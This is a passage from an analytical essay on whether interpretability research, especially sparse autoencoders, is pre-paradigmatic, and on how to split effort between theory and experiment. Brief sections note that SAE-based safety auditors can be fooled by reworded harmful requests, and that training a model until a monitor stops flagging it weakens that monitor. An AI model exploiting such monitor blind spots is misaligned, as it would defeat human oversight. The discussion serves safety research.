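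Many of the useful theorems explained a method that someone had already tried, as with the separation algorithm of 1985, the minimisation of absolute values, and the training tasks of computer vision. LeCun's remark about theorists suggests that this is because they could study endless assumptions, and a method that works surprisingly well narrows the choice. By this standard, SAEs are a good subject for theorists now, but would have been a poor one before anybody had trained them on a language model. In each case, though, the explanation was worth having because it led to something new, such as separation of Gaussian sources or faster scans.

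Practitioners could also work without proofs where failures were obvious. A failed engine stops running, and anyone can hear whether two voices are still mixed. In cryptography, a broken cipher looks the same as a sound one to the people who use it. The street-light post compares early cryptography, before Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy as well. Even modern cryptographers rely on ciphers without a full proof of security, but only after other experts have spent years trying to break them.

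In interpretability, researchers can check a flaw that an SAE points to, but not whether the SAE has missed one. The successes of engineers who built things before they had a theory are therefore a better precedent for using SAEs to find possible flaws than for using them to certify that a model is safe.

Impossibility results partly escape the objection that real networks may violate a theorem's assumptions. Such a result shows that a certain kind of information is not enough, so it applies to every method that uses only that information, including methods not yet invented. Researchers don't need to know a network's true features to learn that reconstruction error alone cannot identify them. They can still hope that real data contain the missing structure, as the continued attempts at nonlinear separation after 1998 illustrate. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training the models,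 which took about two and a half years of GPU time.

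## Whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic and what that would imply

Comon could prove when hidden sources are recoverable because researchers already agreed on what a source was. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a feature is, and many of them call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Some conclude that the field needs theory to clarify its concepts, while others conclude that it is too early for theory. Whether either conclusion follows depends partly on what they mean by "pre-paradigmatic".

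### Kuhn's phases and the looser use

The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn (1962), a historian and philosopher of science. For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement that a research community accepts as a model for further work, together with its concepts, methods and standards. In a pre-paradigmatic field, rival schools each start from their own foundations and disagree even about which facts matter. Once most researchers adopt one approach, they can begin "normal science", solving puzzles with tools they no longer have to defend. Puzzles they cannot solve are anomalies, and if enough build up, the field enters a crisis in which researchers debate its basic assumptions until most of them adopt a new paradigm.

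Kuhn's examples of pre-paradigmatic science include research on electricity in the first half of the 18th century. One school took attraction as the basic phenomenon, another gave equal weight to repulsion, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid. Its members tried to bottle the fluid in a jar of water and so discovered the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked helped persuade most researchers to adopt his theory. This fits Kuhn's claim that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that researchers already consider acute. A new paradigm may leave most other questions open, and Kuhn compares it to a court ruling that later judges have to work out for new cases.

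Interpretability researchers often use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did. In *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a paradigm is roughly any framework that helps people think correctly about the models they study. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, count two in the wider field. Supporters of one believe only models designed to be explained can be explained, while supporters of the other believe black-box models can be too. Barez and colleagues describe three "complementary" paradigms, including the study of trained models and the design of transparent ones. Kuhn's paradigms compete for the same researchers, so these three are closer to lines of research. The field can therefore have anywhere from zero to three paradigms, depending on the definition.

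### An inherited paradigm and two waves

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, which its researchers inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, which models the mind using networks of simple units. The paradigm's basic ideas are that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, that representations can add up linearly, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

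Interpretability's methods also match those of neuroscience. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system by looking for the stimuli that excited them most, much as interpretability researchers now look for the texts that most activate a neuron. Neuroscientists also burn or cool parts of a brain to see what changes. The two fields have similar standards for a good result. A human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston was a notable finding in 2005, and so was a Donald Trump neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

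Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many deep-learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so finding any counted as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis. Neuroscientists had described such neurons as having "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998, and Sharkey finds it curious that interpretability researchers had not borrowed this idea along with the others. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and its main tool, dictionary learning, also came from the older fields.

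Work on "shrinkage" shows what normal science looked like in the second wave. Suppose that only one feature is active, with strength *a*, and that the SAE has learned its direction correctly. The SAE then chooses the code *f* that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f ,$$

which gives *f* = *a* − λ/2 if *a* is large enough. The sparsity penalty therefore makes active features look weaker than they are. Researchers treated this as a puzzle and found several solutions, such as the TopK SAE, which has no penalty. They did not have to ask whether features were the right parts to look for.

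Other anomalies raised exactly that question. By June 2025 Sharkey thought that the second wave had entered its own crisis, and that the negative results of Smith and colleagues on practical tasks had been the last straw. He suggests that parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations, might resolve most of the anomalies:

| Anomaly | How parameter decomposition might resolve it |
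|---|---|
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism |
| Some features have several dimensions, with unclear boundaries | Mechanisms can have several dimensions, and the shortest description of the network sets their boundaries |
| Features form geometric patterns that the theory does not explain | The patterns reflect which mechanisms act on which regions of activation space |
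| Small dictionaries miss features, and large ones contain features that are not basic | Components must add up to the original weights, so no mechanism can be missing |
| Features split and absorb one another | The same requirement limits how sparse and simple components can become |
| Some representations span several layers or attention heads | One component can span them too |
| Results on practical tasks are mixed | No explanation offered |

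Sharkey stresses that these solutions are theoretical and that the methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to confirm them. The gap in the last row matters more than it may seem. By his own account, practical failures pushed the field into crisis, and a new paradigm has to solve the problems that researchers find acute. Supporters of parameter decomposition would have to do better on practical tasks or convince their colleagues that the other anomalies matter more.

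Sharkey also concedes that his conclusion depends on the parent field. Viewed as part of machine learning, interpretability could validly count as pre-paradigmatic, since its researchers have had to fight for recognition there and to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He prefers the other view because it feels natural to him, given how he entered the field. This is a large concession, because a paradigm in Kuhn's sense belongs to a community. Whether interpretability has one should therefore depend on which standards its researchers share, and their disputes about SAEs suggest that they share few standards for judging a decomposition.

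### Replies to Sharkey

Some commenters doubt that the paradigm belongs to neuroscience. One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who has a background in neuroscience, points out that the borrowed ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when researchers in AI, psychology and neuroscience worked closely together. The methods are not specific to neuroscience either, because scientists in almost every field switch something off to see what happens.

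Another commenter objects that the history leaves out explainable AI research, whose methods had already run into many of the same problems. The commenter recommends a 2017 paper by Jonas and Kording, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which shows the danger of inheriting a paradigm uncritically. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped one game but not the others, which might suggest that each game has its own transistors, but anyone who knows how a processor works can see that this is wrong.

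Adam Shai agrees with much of Sharkey's post but questions whether parameter decomposition differs in kind from earlier work. He shows that Sharkey's paragraph about its new foundations reads just as well with "parameter" replaced by "activation". Shai also suspects that the right framework is missing altogether. Experiments on artificial networks have been easy for years, and he takes the limited progress in that time as weak evidence against the inherited approach. Sharkey replies that parameter decomposition resembles earlier work because it is meant to fix that work's anomalies. He thinks current ideas are closer to the right framework than Shai believes, and that slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show how far researchers need to look.

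Shai's substitution works because anyone can define features by mechanisms. The requirement that components add up to the known weights is harder to copy, since an SAE has no fixed total that its dictionary must match. But a commenter points out that researchers might explain a few components and be left with one large component they cannot explain. The sum would still be exact because the large component would contain everything the others miss, so the requirement does not by itself solve the problem of incomplete dictionaries.

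A commenter called TsviBT thinks the argument misses what people mean by "pre-paradigmatic", which is that the field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and thinks they need a word for this. When another commenter suggests saying that interpretability "lacks good paradigms", TsviBT replies that a single term would also mark out a category of fields that share features and call for a similar approach to research. The other commenter asks what the term adds beyond the hope that good paradigms exist and the advice to work accordingly. The exchange does not settle what that advice would be, though the choice between theory and experiment depends on it.

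In a later essay on neurons, Cammarata argues that superposition was not what made them polysemantic. If he is right, the second wave in Sharkey's history may have solved the wrong problem. He wants researchers to return to "rapid normal science on the network itself", with many AI agents testing explanations of neurons and circuits. But normal science requires wide agreement on the basic picture, and several prominent researchers reject his. Cammarata also now interprets a circuit he studied in 2019 very differently, which is typical of a crisis in Kuhn's sense, where researchers disagree about what their best-known examples show.

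### Three attempts to supply what is missing

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that theorists are already assembling a "mechanics" of how networks learn. Its evidence is that theorists can solve simplified networks exactly and describe what happens as networks become infinitely wide or deep. They have also found simple empirical laws, such as those for how performance improves with scale, and have separated the effects of some training settings from one another. Networks with different architectures and training data also develop similar representations, though how similar depends on the measure.

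The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is a good example of what such a theory can do. If a network has width *n*, theorists write the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0\, n^{c}$$

and ask which exponent *c* lets a very wide network keep learning useful features without becoming unstable. For an exponent of −1, a network 16 times as wide needs one sixteenth of the learning rate. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one. The theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths, but the prediction is useful and easy to check.

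Learning mechanics differs from the recovery theorems for SAEs in what it tries to prove. Its supporters prefer accurate predictions about typical behaviour to strict guarantees for the worst case, and they advise newcomers to run experiments often. It might nevertheless help with those theorems' weakest point, their assumptions. The paper names four assumptions behind much interpretability research:

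- Features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Features and circuits are confined to particular parts of the network.
- Each of them matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler modules.

A theory of learning could show when these assumptions hold by deriving them from the training process and the statistics of the data. If it predicted how often features occur together, for example, researchers would know whether Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to a given model.

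So far this is mostly a promise, since the paper lists the formal definition of a feature among ten open problems that it expects theorists to solve within the next decade. It also acknowledges that the objects theorists understand are primitive compared with language models, and that a mechanics would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. It compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Biologists have often made progress on questions that physicists could not yet answer, so the comparison gives interpretability researchers no reason to wait for a mechanics.

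*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates two meanings of "feature". It can refer to a vehicle, which is something inside the network, such as a direction, or to the content, which is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve in an image. Recovery theorems are about vehicles, so a proof that an SAE has found the right direction does not show whether that direction represents cats or merely cat-shaped things.

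Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the only real one, and the most useful level depends on the question. Feature splitting would then be less of a problem, because two dictionaries could both be correct even if one had a single entry for dogs and the other had an entry for each breed. Williams and colleagues suggest judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

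This weakens, but does not remove, the case for guarantees of a single correct dictionary. Two dictionaries that differ by a 45-degree rotation do not describe a network at different levels. An entry that seems to detect words starting with S but ignores "short" is misleading at any level, so researchers who accept several decompositions still need to tell good ones from bad.

The best evidence that conceptual work is useful comes from research on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model might be accurate without any special access to its own states, by drawing on general information about systems like itself. This distinction led directly to a better experiment, without the need for a theorem. Later researchers tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better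 than a second model trained on its outputs.

But philosophical work can also produce rival schools. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. This sounds closer to a search for the right answer than Williams and colleagues' view does.

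*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) called for a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. The essay began as an attempt to formalise "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits compete during training and that selection favours some of them. The predictions turned out to depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and the obvious answers seem inconsistent with one another. These definitions had looked like implementation details but proved to be the main source of confusion. The attempt was useful because it exposed this problem, though it has not yet produced a definition. The essay proposes looking for parts of a network that training selects together.

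### From immaturity to strategy

People have used the claim that the field is immature in TsviBT's sense to argue for theory, against theory and for a variety of approaches. So even if the claim is true, it cannot be enough to establish any of these conclusions.

The argument for putting theory first is that researchers can't settle claims about features while they mean different things by "feature", so they should define their terms first. This assumes that they can work out good definitions before they know much more about networks. The research on introspection supports this assumption, but the research on neurons counts against it. Theorists defined features precisely, as the sparse sources of an activation, and may have defined something that MLP neurons don't contain. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that even a flawed theory can lead to useful experiments. The fluid theory of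 electricity was badly flawed, yet it gave people a reason to try an experiment that led to the Leyden jar, and the superposition hypothesis similarly led researchers to SAEs. But this only supports proposing bold hypotheses and testing them. It gives no special support to recovery proofs, which assume a hypothesis is true.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue for a kind of theory that needs no definition of a feature. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Testing 10,000 independent points at a threshold of 0.1% should produce about ten false positives when there is no real effect. Méloux and colleagues see the same problem in interpretability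 methods that find plausible explanations in random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

This proposal rests on the safer premise that some errors come from careless inference rather than ignorance of the subject. Neuroscientists could correct for multiple tests without a theory of the brain, and interpretability researchers can likewise already compare a trained network with a random one. But better statistics can show only that a finding is unlikely to be an accident. To decide which alternative explanations to consider, researchers still need some idea of what a network might be doing.

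The opposite argument is that there is nothing stable to formalise yet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues came close to it in *Zoom In* (2020), where they noted that it is hard even to formalise what the interesting claims about a whole network would be. They proposed studying tiny circuits instead, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when it changes. This counts against theory only if all useful theory depends on the disputed concepts and experiments are less vulnerable to confused concepts than proofs are. The first assumption is false, since neither impossibility results nor the correction for multiple tests requires a definition of a feature. The second is doubtful, because the circuit that Cammarata now thinks they misread comes from *Zoom In*, and SAE researchers spent years on reconstruction scores.

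Uncertainty about the right framework is a reason to support a variety of approaches. Sharkey says he does not know how far that framework is from current ideas, and he would support work that departs from them more than his own does. This makes sense if different approaches would fail for different reasons. If two approaches each have a 20% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If they succeed or fail together because both depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still 20%. Variety in assumptions therefore matters more than variety in method. Supporting both theorists and experimenters, for example, would have added little protection against a mistake about superposition, because most of them made the same assumptions about it.

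Kuhn's account also gives an argument against variety. An immature field already has rival schools, and its researchers become more productive once they stop rebuilding the foundations and work on the same puzzles. Anyone arguing for more variety has to add that the field might otherwise settle on the wrong approach and find it hard to leave. The years of work on SAEs make this plausible. But that work also produced the measurements of absorption and instability that exposed the method's problems, and a field divided among many small schools might have taken longer to discover those problems.

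Kuhn warns that each side in a dispute over paradigms argues from its own standards. In interpretability, someone who values guarantees faults sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for learning different features in different training runs, while someone who values practical results faults them for performing worse than a linear probe. Such arguments can persuade, but they cannot compel agreement from anyone who rejects the standard. A method could help resolve the dispute by doing much better than its rivals on a problem that both sides consider pressing, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

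Shai asked what difference the label should make to a typical researcher, and Sharkey replied that he was not sure it made much. He might once have used it to urge interpretability researchers to learn more computational neuroscience. He thinks that would have saved them some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability has since largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

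## The cost of waiting for theory and the division of effort

Researchers who agree that interpretability is immature still have to decide what to do until there is a better theory. If they wait for recovery guarantees, companies will go on making safety decisions without tools that might have helped. If they don't, they may work for years on methods that a theorem would have ruled out, and other people may trust those methods too much.

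### What waiting costs and what it saves

Companies release new models whether or not anyone can inspect them properly. Lindsey wants most of Anthropic's interpretability work to help within 6 to 18 months, and researchers have proved few theorems that quickly. After Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence alone cannot identify nonlinear mixtures, more than a decade passed before anyone proved that a method with more information could identify them. People who have to monitor next year's model cannot wait that long. Waiting would also give theorists less to explain, since researchers discovered feature absorption by training SAEs and examining them.

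People can easily overestimate how much effort waiting for theory would save. A theorem saves effort only if it exists, applies to the method in question, and leads researchers to stop. Researchers kept trying to separate nonlinear mixtures by independence alone for two decades after a proof that it was impossible. People already experimenting with SAEs produced perhaps the most useful warning for SAE researchers, a proof that too few active entries drive training away from the true dictionary.

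False confidence is the more serious problem. Joshi and colleagues list interventions that worked in researchers' tests but failed elsewhere. Edits to a model's knowledge stop working when someone paraphrases the question, steering vectors have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes fail when the data change. With a guarantee, users would know which assumption to check before deployment and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

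Ladner and Althoff show how this could mislead a safety auditor. An auditor reading SAE features sees that a request is about growing a pathogen and blocks it. When the request is reworded slightly but keeps its meaning, the strongest features describe workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let it through.

Joshi and colleagues use such failures to argue against a purely pragmatic approach. They say that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They therefore attribute SAE probes' poor results on unfamiliar data to a lack of identifiability. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful intent also had no recovery guarantee, yet it was almost perfect on unfamiliar data.

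### Leads and assurances

An unproved method does little harm if its user can check its results. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. A grandmaster can try such a concept in a few games and drop it if it doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence without guarantees may be enough for exploration, but not where safety depends on it.

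Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden fault and that an auditing tool never raises a false alarm. Every fault the tool finds is a gain, even if it misses most of them. But if the tool misses 10% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.1%, and if it misses 90%, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Anyone who wants to rely on a clean result therefore has to know how often the tool misses faults. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults and counting how many the tool finds, but the estimate may hold only for faults like those they planted.

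It also matters whether a user can reverse a decision. A company can replace an unproved tool that fails as one of several monitors, but it cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them because an audit found no problems. Training a model until a monitor stops flagging problems is only partly reversible, since the company can return to an earlier version of the model but may no longer be able to use the monitor as an independent check.

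Waiting for a theorem is riskier and less useful when a deadline is near, because the theorem may arrive too late. Urgency is therefore a good reason to use unproved tools to find leads, but it does not make a clean result from those tools reliable enough to count as an assurance.

Users may also need less than a full recovery guarantee. Joshi and colleagues suggest matching the guarantee to the task:

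- To sort inputs into two classes, it is enough to recover the representation up to an affine change (a linear map plus a shift), because a flat boundary between the classes stays flat.
- To steer a model, a user may need the right subspace for a concept but not the individual directions within it.
- To edit a single piece of knowledge, the user needs the individual directions.

Someone who only wants a classifier therefore has no reason to wait for a proof that the dictionary is unique. Joshi and colleagues offer these matches between uses and guarantees as a starting point. They still list finding the weakest guarantee that suffices for steering and editing as a research question.

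### Kitcher's model of divided labour

A field can have some people work on theory while others experiment. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, but if they all choose it, the community fails in cases where only model building would have worked.

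Kitcher describes each approach by the chance that it succeeds with *n* people working on it. One form he considers is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}).$$

The ceiling *p_i* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* sets how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. Kitcher assumes, to simplify the algebra, that the two approaches cannot both succeed. For a community of *N* people, the best number to put on the first approach is then

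$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k} .$$

At this point the last person on each approach adds the same amount to the chance of success. Dividing the community is best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*, so the case for dividing is stronger if the community is large, extra people help quickly, or the approaches are similarly promising. For example, with 100 people, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* = 0.1, the best split puts 53 people on the better approach and has a 0.894 chance of success, compared with 0.600 if everyone joins that approach.

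Kitcher also shows that people who care only about winning a prize may divide themselves well between approaches. If everyone in the successful group has an equal chance of the prize, joining a small group can be attractive even if its approach is less promising. In the same example, prize-seekers settle at a split of 68 to 32, which gives a 0.887 chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

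If an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, the first person to switch to it adds almost nothing, so a large community can remain stuck on another approach. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move several people at once. Large interpretability teams can do this too, but by moving people they can also leave an approach with too few researchers. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Lindsey's team at Anthropic have both shifted towards practical work.

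In a second model, Kitcher considers two rival theories, exactly one of which is true. The first is true with probability *q*₁ and the second with the lower probability *q*₂. If everybody works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everybody works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If it divides its effort, it gains a smaller amount *u*₂ once the true theory overcomes its problems, which happens with probability *p*. Dividing is better if

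$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1 .$$

If the two theories have probabilities of 55% and 45% and *p* = 0.5, dividing effort between them is better as long as *u*₂ is more than a fifth of *u*₁. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, dividing is never better. When acting immediately is very valuable, *u*₁ is higher relative to *u*₂, which favours concentrating on the likelier theory. In interpretability, this model fits the dispute over superposition in neurons better than the choice between theory and experiment, because theory and experiment can both succeed.

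### Credit, consensus and variety

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates effort especially well where a second success adds little benefit to society. The chemists, for example, need to find the structure of their molecule only once. But in interpretability a second success can be very valuable. A proof that an existing SAE recovers the right parts would be a second success, and it would let people use the SAE in ways they currently cannot.

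*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. The objection matters here because most of the benchmark scores that Chanin audited could not tell similar SAE designs apart, so rewarding whoever first reports a better score may reward luck. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions inside and outside science shape the division of effort. This is relevant to a field where companies decide what many researchers work on.

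Communication matters as well as credit. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists try to determine which of two hypotheses is true. They start with random opinions, run noisy experiments, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Over 10,000 runs of each arrangement, groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours found the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw everything. This may be because a run of misleading results can lead a fully connected group to abandon the better hypothesis all at once. But when fully connected groups of ten found the truth, they did so about five times faster.

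The superposition hypothesis spread through a small, well-connected field, and most researchers then built on it. Zollman's result suggests that such a field would benefit from protecting a few doubters, unless the deadline is so near that speed matters more than accuracy. The result is only suggestive here, because his model assumes that all scientists are alike and that the hypotheses are fixed in advance.

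Kitcher's first model also assumes that anyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. Nobody can do this for a dictionary learned from a language model, so an approach may seem to succeed when it has failed. Researchers also judge success by different standards. Someone who wants a guarantee and someone who wants a better classifier would assign different chances of success to the same approach, and would therefore recommend different divisions of effort.

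### An invented example with 100 researchers

Suppose that 100 researchers want a method good enough for a particular safety task, and that both theory and experiment might provide one. All the numbers here are invented. With *n* people on theory and *m* = 100 − *n* on experiment, the chances of success are

$$T = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-n/20}), \qquad E = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-m/40}).$$

Experiment has the higher maximum chance of success, but theory needs fewer people to get close to its maximum. Both approaches can succeed, unlike in Kitcher's first model, and their successes are independent. If theory succeeds with probability *T* and experiment with probability *E*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *T*)(1 − *E*).

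If everyone works on experiments, the chance of success is about 0.55. Moving 25 people to theory raises it to about 0.61, because the last 25 experimenters add only 0.04 but would add 0.11 as theorists. The exact split hardly matters, since any number of theorists between 10 and 50 gives a chance of at least 0.58.

If a near deadline cut theory's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.05, because few proofs would be ready in time, the best choice would be to put everyone on experiment. The split of 25 and 75 would lower the chance of success to 0.53. This conclusion is fragile, because with a ceiling of 0.06 it would again be worth having a few theorists. The example also assumes that the deadline does not affect experimenters. If it halved their ceiling to 0.3, the best split would have about 15 theorists, although they would raise the chance of success by less than 0.01.

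The benefit of dividing effort also depends on how independent the approaches are. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* defends running several projects in parallel because nobody knows which will succeed, but notes that projects with highly correlated risks tend to succeed together. In the example with the distant deadline, suppose that both approaches work only if superposition is real, which has a probability of 60%, and that unlimited experiment would be certain to succeed if it is. Each approach has the same chance of success as before for any number of people, but the split of 25 and 75 now gives a 0.54 chance of success, slightly less than experiment alone.

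### When theory and experiment help each other

So far the two approaches have been substitutes, but theorists often explain or improve methods that experimenters are already using. Suppose that theorists can raise the ceiling of experiment from 0.6 to as much as 0.7:

$$E = \big(0.6 + 0.1\,(1 - e^{-n/20})\big)(1 - e^{-m/40}) .$$

Even with the near deadline, the best number of theorists is then about 19, and the chance of success rises from 0.55 to 0.59. Most of this gain comes from better experiments, not from the small chance that theory succeeds by itself.

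Someone who wants an assurance may need both a method that works and a theorem that applies to it. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is *T* × *E*, which is zero if everyone does the same kind of work. The table compares the four cases.

| Researchers on theory | Either is enough, distant deadline | Either is enough, near deadline | Near deadline, theory helps experiment | Both needed, distant deadline |
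|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

When both are needed, the best split has about 41 theorists. Cutting theory's ceiling to 0.05 does not change this, because it reduces the chance of having both by the same factor for every split. But that chance is then only 0.02 even with the best split, so moving people around cannot solve the problem. If the deadline is near and the use requires an assurance, it is sensible not to rely on interpretability for that use.

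The example leaves out how experiments influence theory. In earlier fields, most useful theorems explained a method that someone had already tried. If theorists depend on experimenters, a field without experimenters would soon have little worth proving. This favours keeping a substantial number of experimenters even if the deadline is far away.

### What AI provers and research agents change

By late 2026, AI systems were proving hard theorems in bulk, often with software-checked proofs. Suppose that, in the example, this lets each theorist do the work of five, while either theory or experiment alone is still enough for success and the deadline is distant. The best number of theorists then falls from about 27 to 13, and the chance of success rises from 0.61 to 0.67. Easier proofs therefore make theory more valuable without requiring more theorists.

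If AI agents speed up experimenters by the same factor, the chance of success rises to about 0.72. More labour can add almost nothing, because the ceilings limit the chance to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Researchers could do better only by raising the ceilings. If better assumptions raised theory's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.5, the limit would rise to 0.80.

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real network. Recovery theorems for features that rarely occur together will not apply to a model whose features form hierarchies, however many provers produce. Provers can still expose an assumption that is too weak, as happened when Nelson and colleagues formalised their proofs, but only measurements on a real SAE showed how far that SAE was from meeting the theorem's requirements.

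Agents do very well where a benchmark defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' results.

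Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that researchers could already measure. They warn that automated research is more dangerous where people must rely on flawed human judgement to decide whether something works, because errors can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes between common failures, which benchmarks can quantify, and the success of alignment research, which is still very hard to measure.

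Decomposition has mostly been the kind of problem such agents would find hard. If they had tried to improve reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, they would have optimised a score that can favour a wrong dictionary over the true one, and so reached the wrong answer faster than humans did. Agents would be better used to test explanations of neurons and circuits, as Cammarata proposes, provided that the tests include predictions about texts that were not used to form the explanation.

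Choosing the right assumptions is probably the bottleneck for now. But agents can propose assumptions too, and the finding that human ideas did not help them gives reason to doubt that people will remain better at it. Designing a test that can show an assumption is wrong may be harder. Agents can try many assumptions with little effort once such a test exists, but until then, more theorems and experiments may only produce more work based on the same mistaken assumption.

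Quick proofs also weaken the argument for waiting. If a prover can settle within days whether a new method recovers a network's parts under stated conditions, researchers can build the method first and ask for the proof later. They can also ask for impossibility results before spending a year on a method that cannot work. Theory then no longer has to delay experiment by years, at least for precisely stated questions.

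### Policies that do not require waiting

The simplest policy is to measure how well real models meet the conditions of existing theorems. Agents could do most of the measuring, and some conditions, such as the overlap condition of Nelson and colleagues, take little effort to check. If laboratories published these measurements with their SAEs, theorists would know which assumptions to drop and users would know which guarantees to ignore.

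Verification software offers more limited guarantees, such as bounds on an SAE's reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable when someone reworded a request, even if the model were dangerous. A guarantee of stability is therefore useful only if the SAE is also faithful to the model.

Theorists can also start from anomalies that experimenters have recorded. Joshi and colleagues point out that several edits to a model's knowledge often interfere with each other, whereas researchers can add up "task vectors", changes to the weights that each improve one skill. They ask whether the overlap between features predicts when combinations fail, and whether stronger identifiability makes combinations more reliable. A theorist who works on these questions can test a proof's assumptions against known failures, and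 is less likely to prove something about features that no network contains.

The last policy concerns how researchers report their results. In their position paper on disclosure, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers on mechanistic interpretability often report that an intervention changed a model's behaviour, but do not explain why this shows that their proposed mechanism was responsible. They want every paper to state whether it makes a causal claim. A paper that does would also have to:

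- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions behind it in a numbered section
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it
- discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail

Lin and Liu borrow this norm from econometrics, where stating assumptions gave people something definite to argue about, though it did not end disputes. Their main example is a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of a circuit that helps GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues replaced activations in one run of the model with activations from another and observed how the output changed. Under the proposed norm, they would have had to state that their circuit includes every relevant pathway and that the replacement does not activate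 a parallel one. The next year, Makelov and colleagues showed that a related technique can change behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally depend on.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them, and none tested whether an assumption was false. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so in part. The other two clearly kept the score and the assumptions apart, and both were written to expose failures of existing methods. However, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts don't show how common these omissions are in the field.

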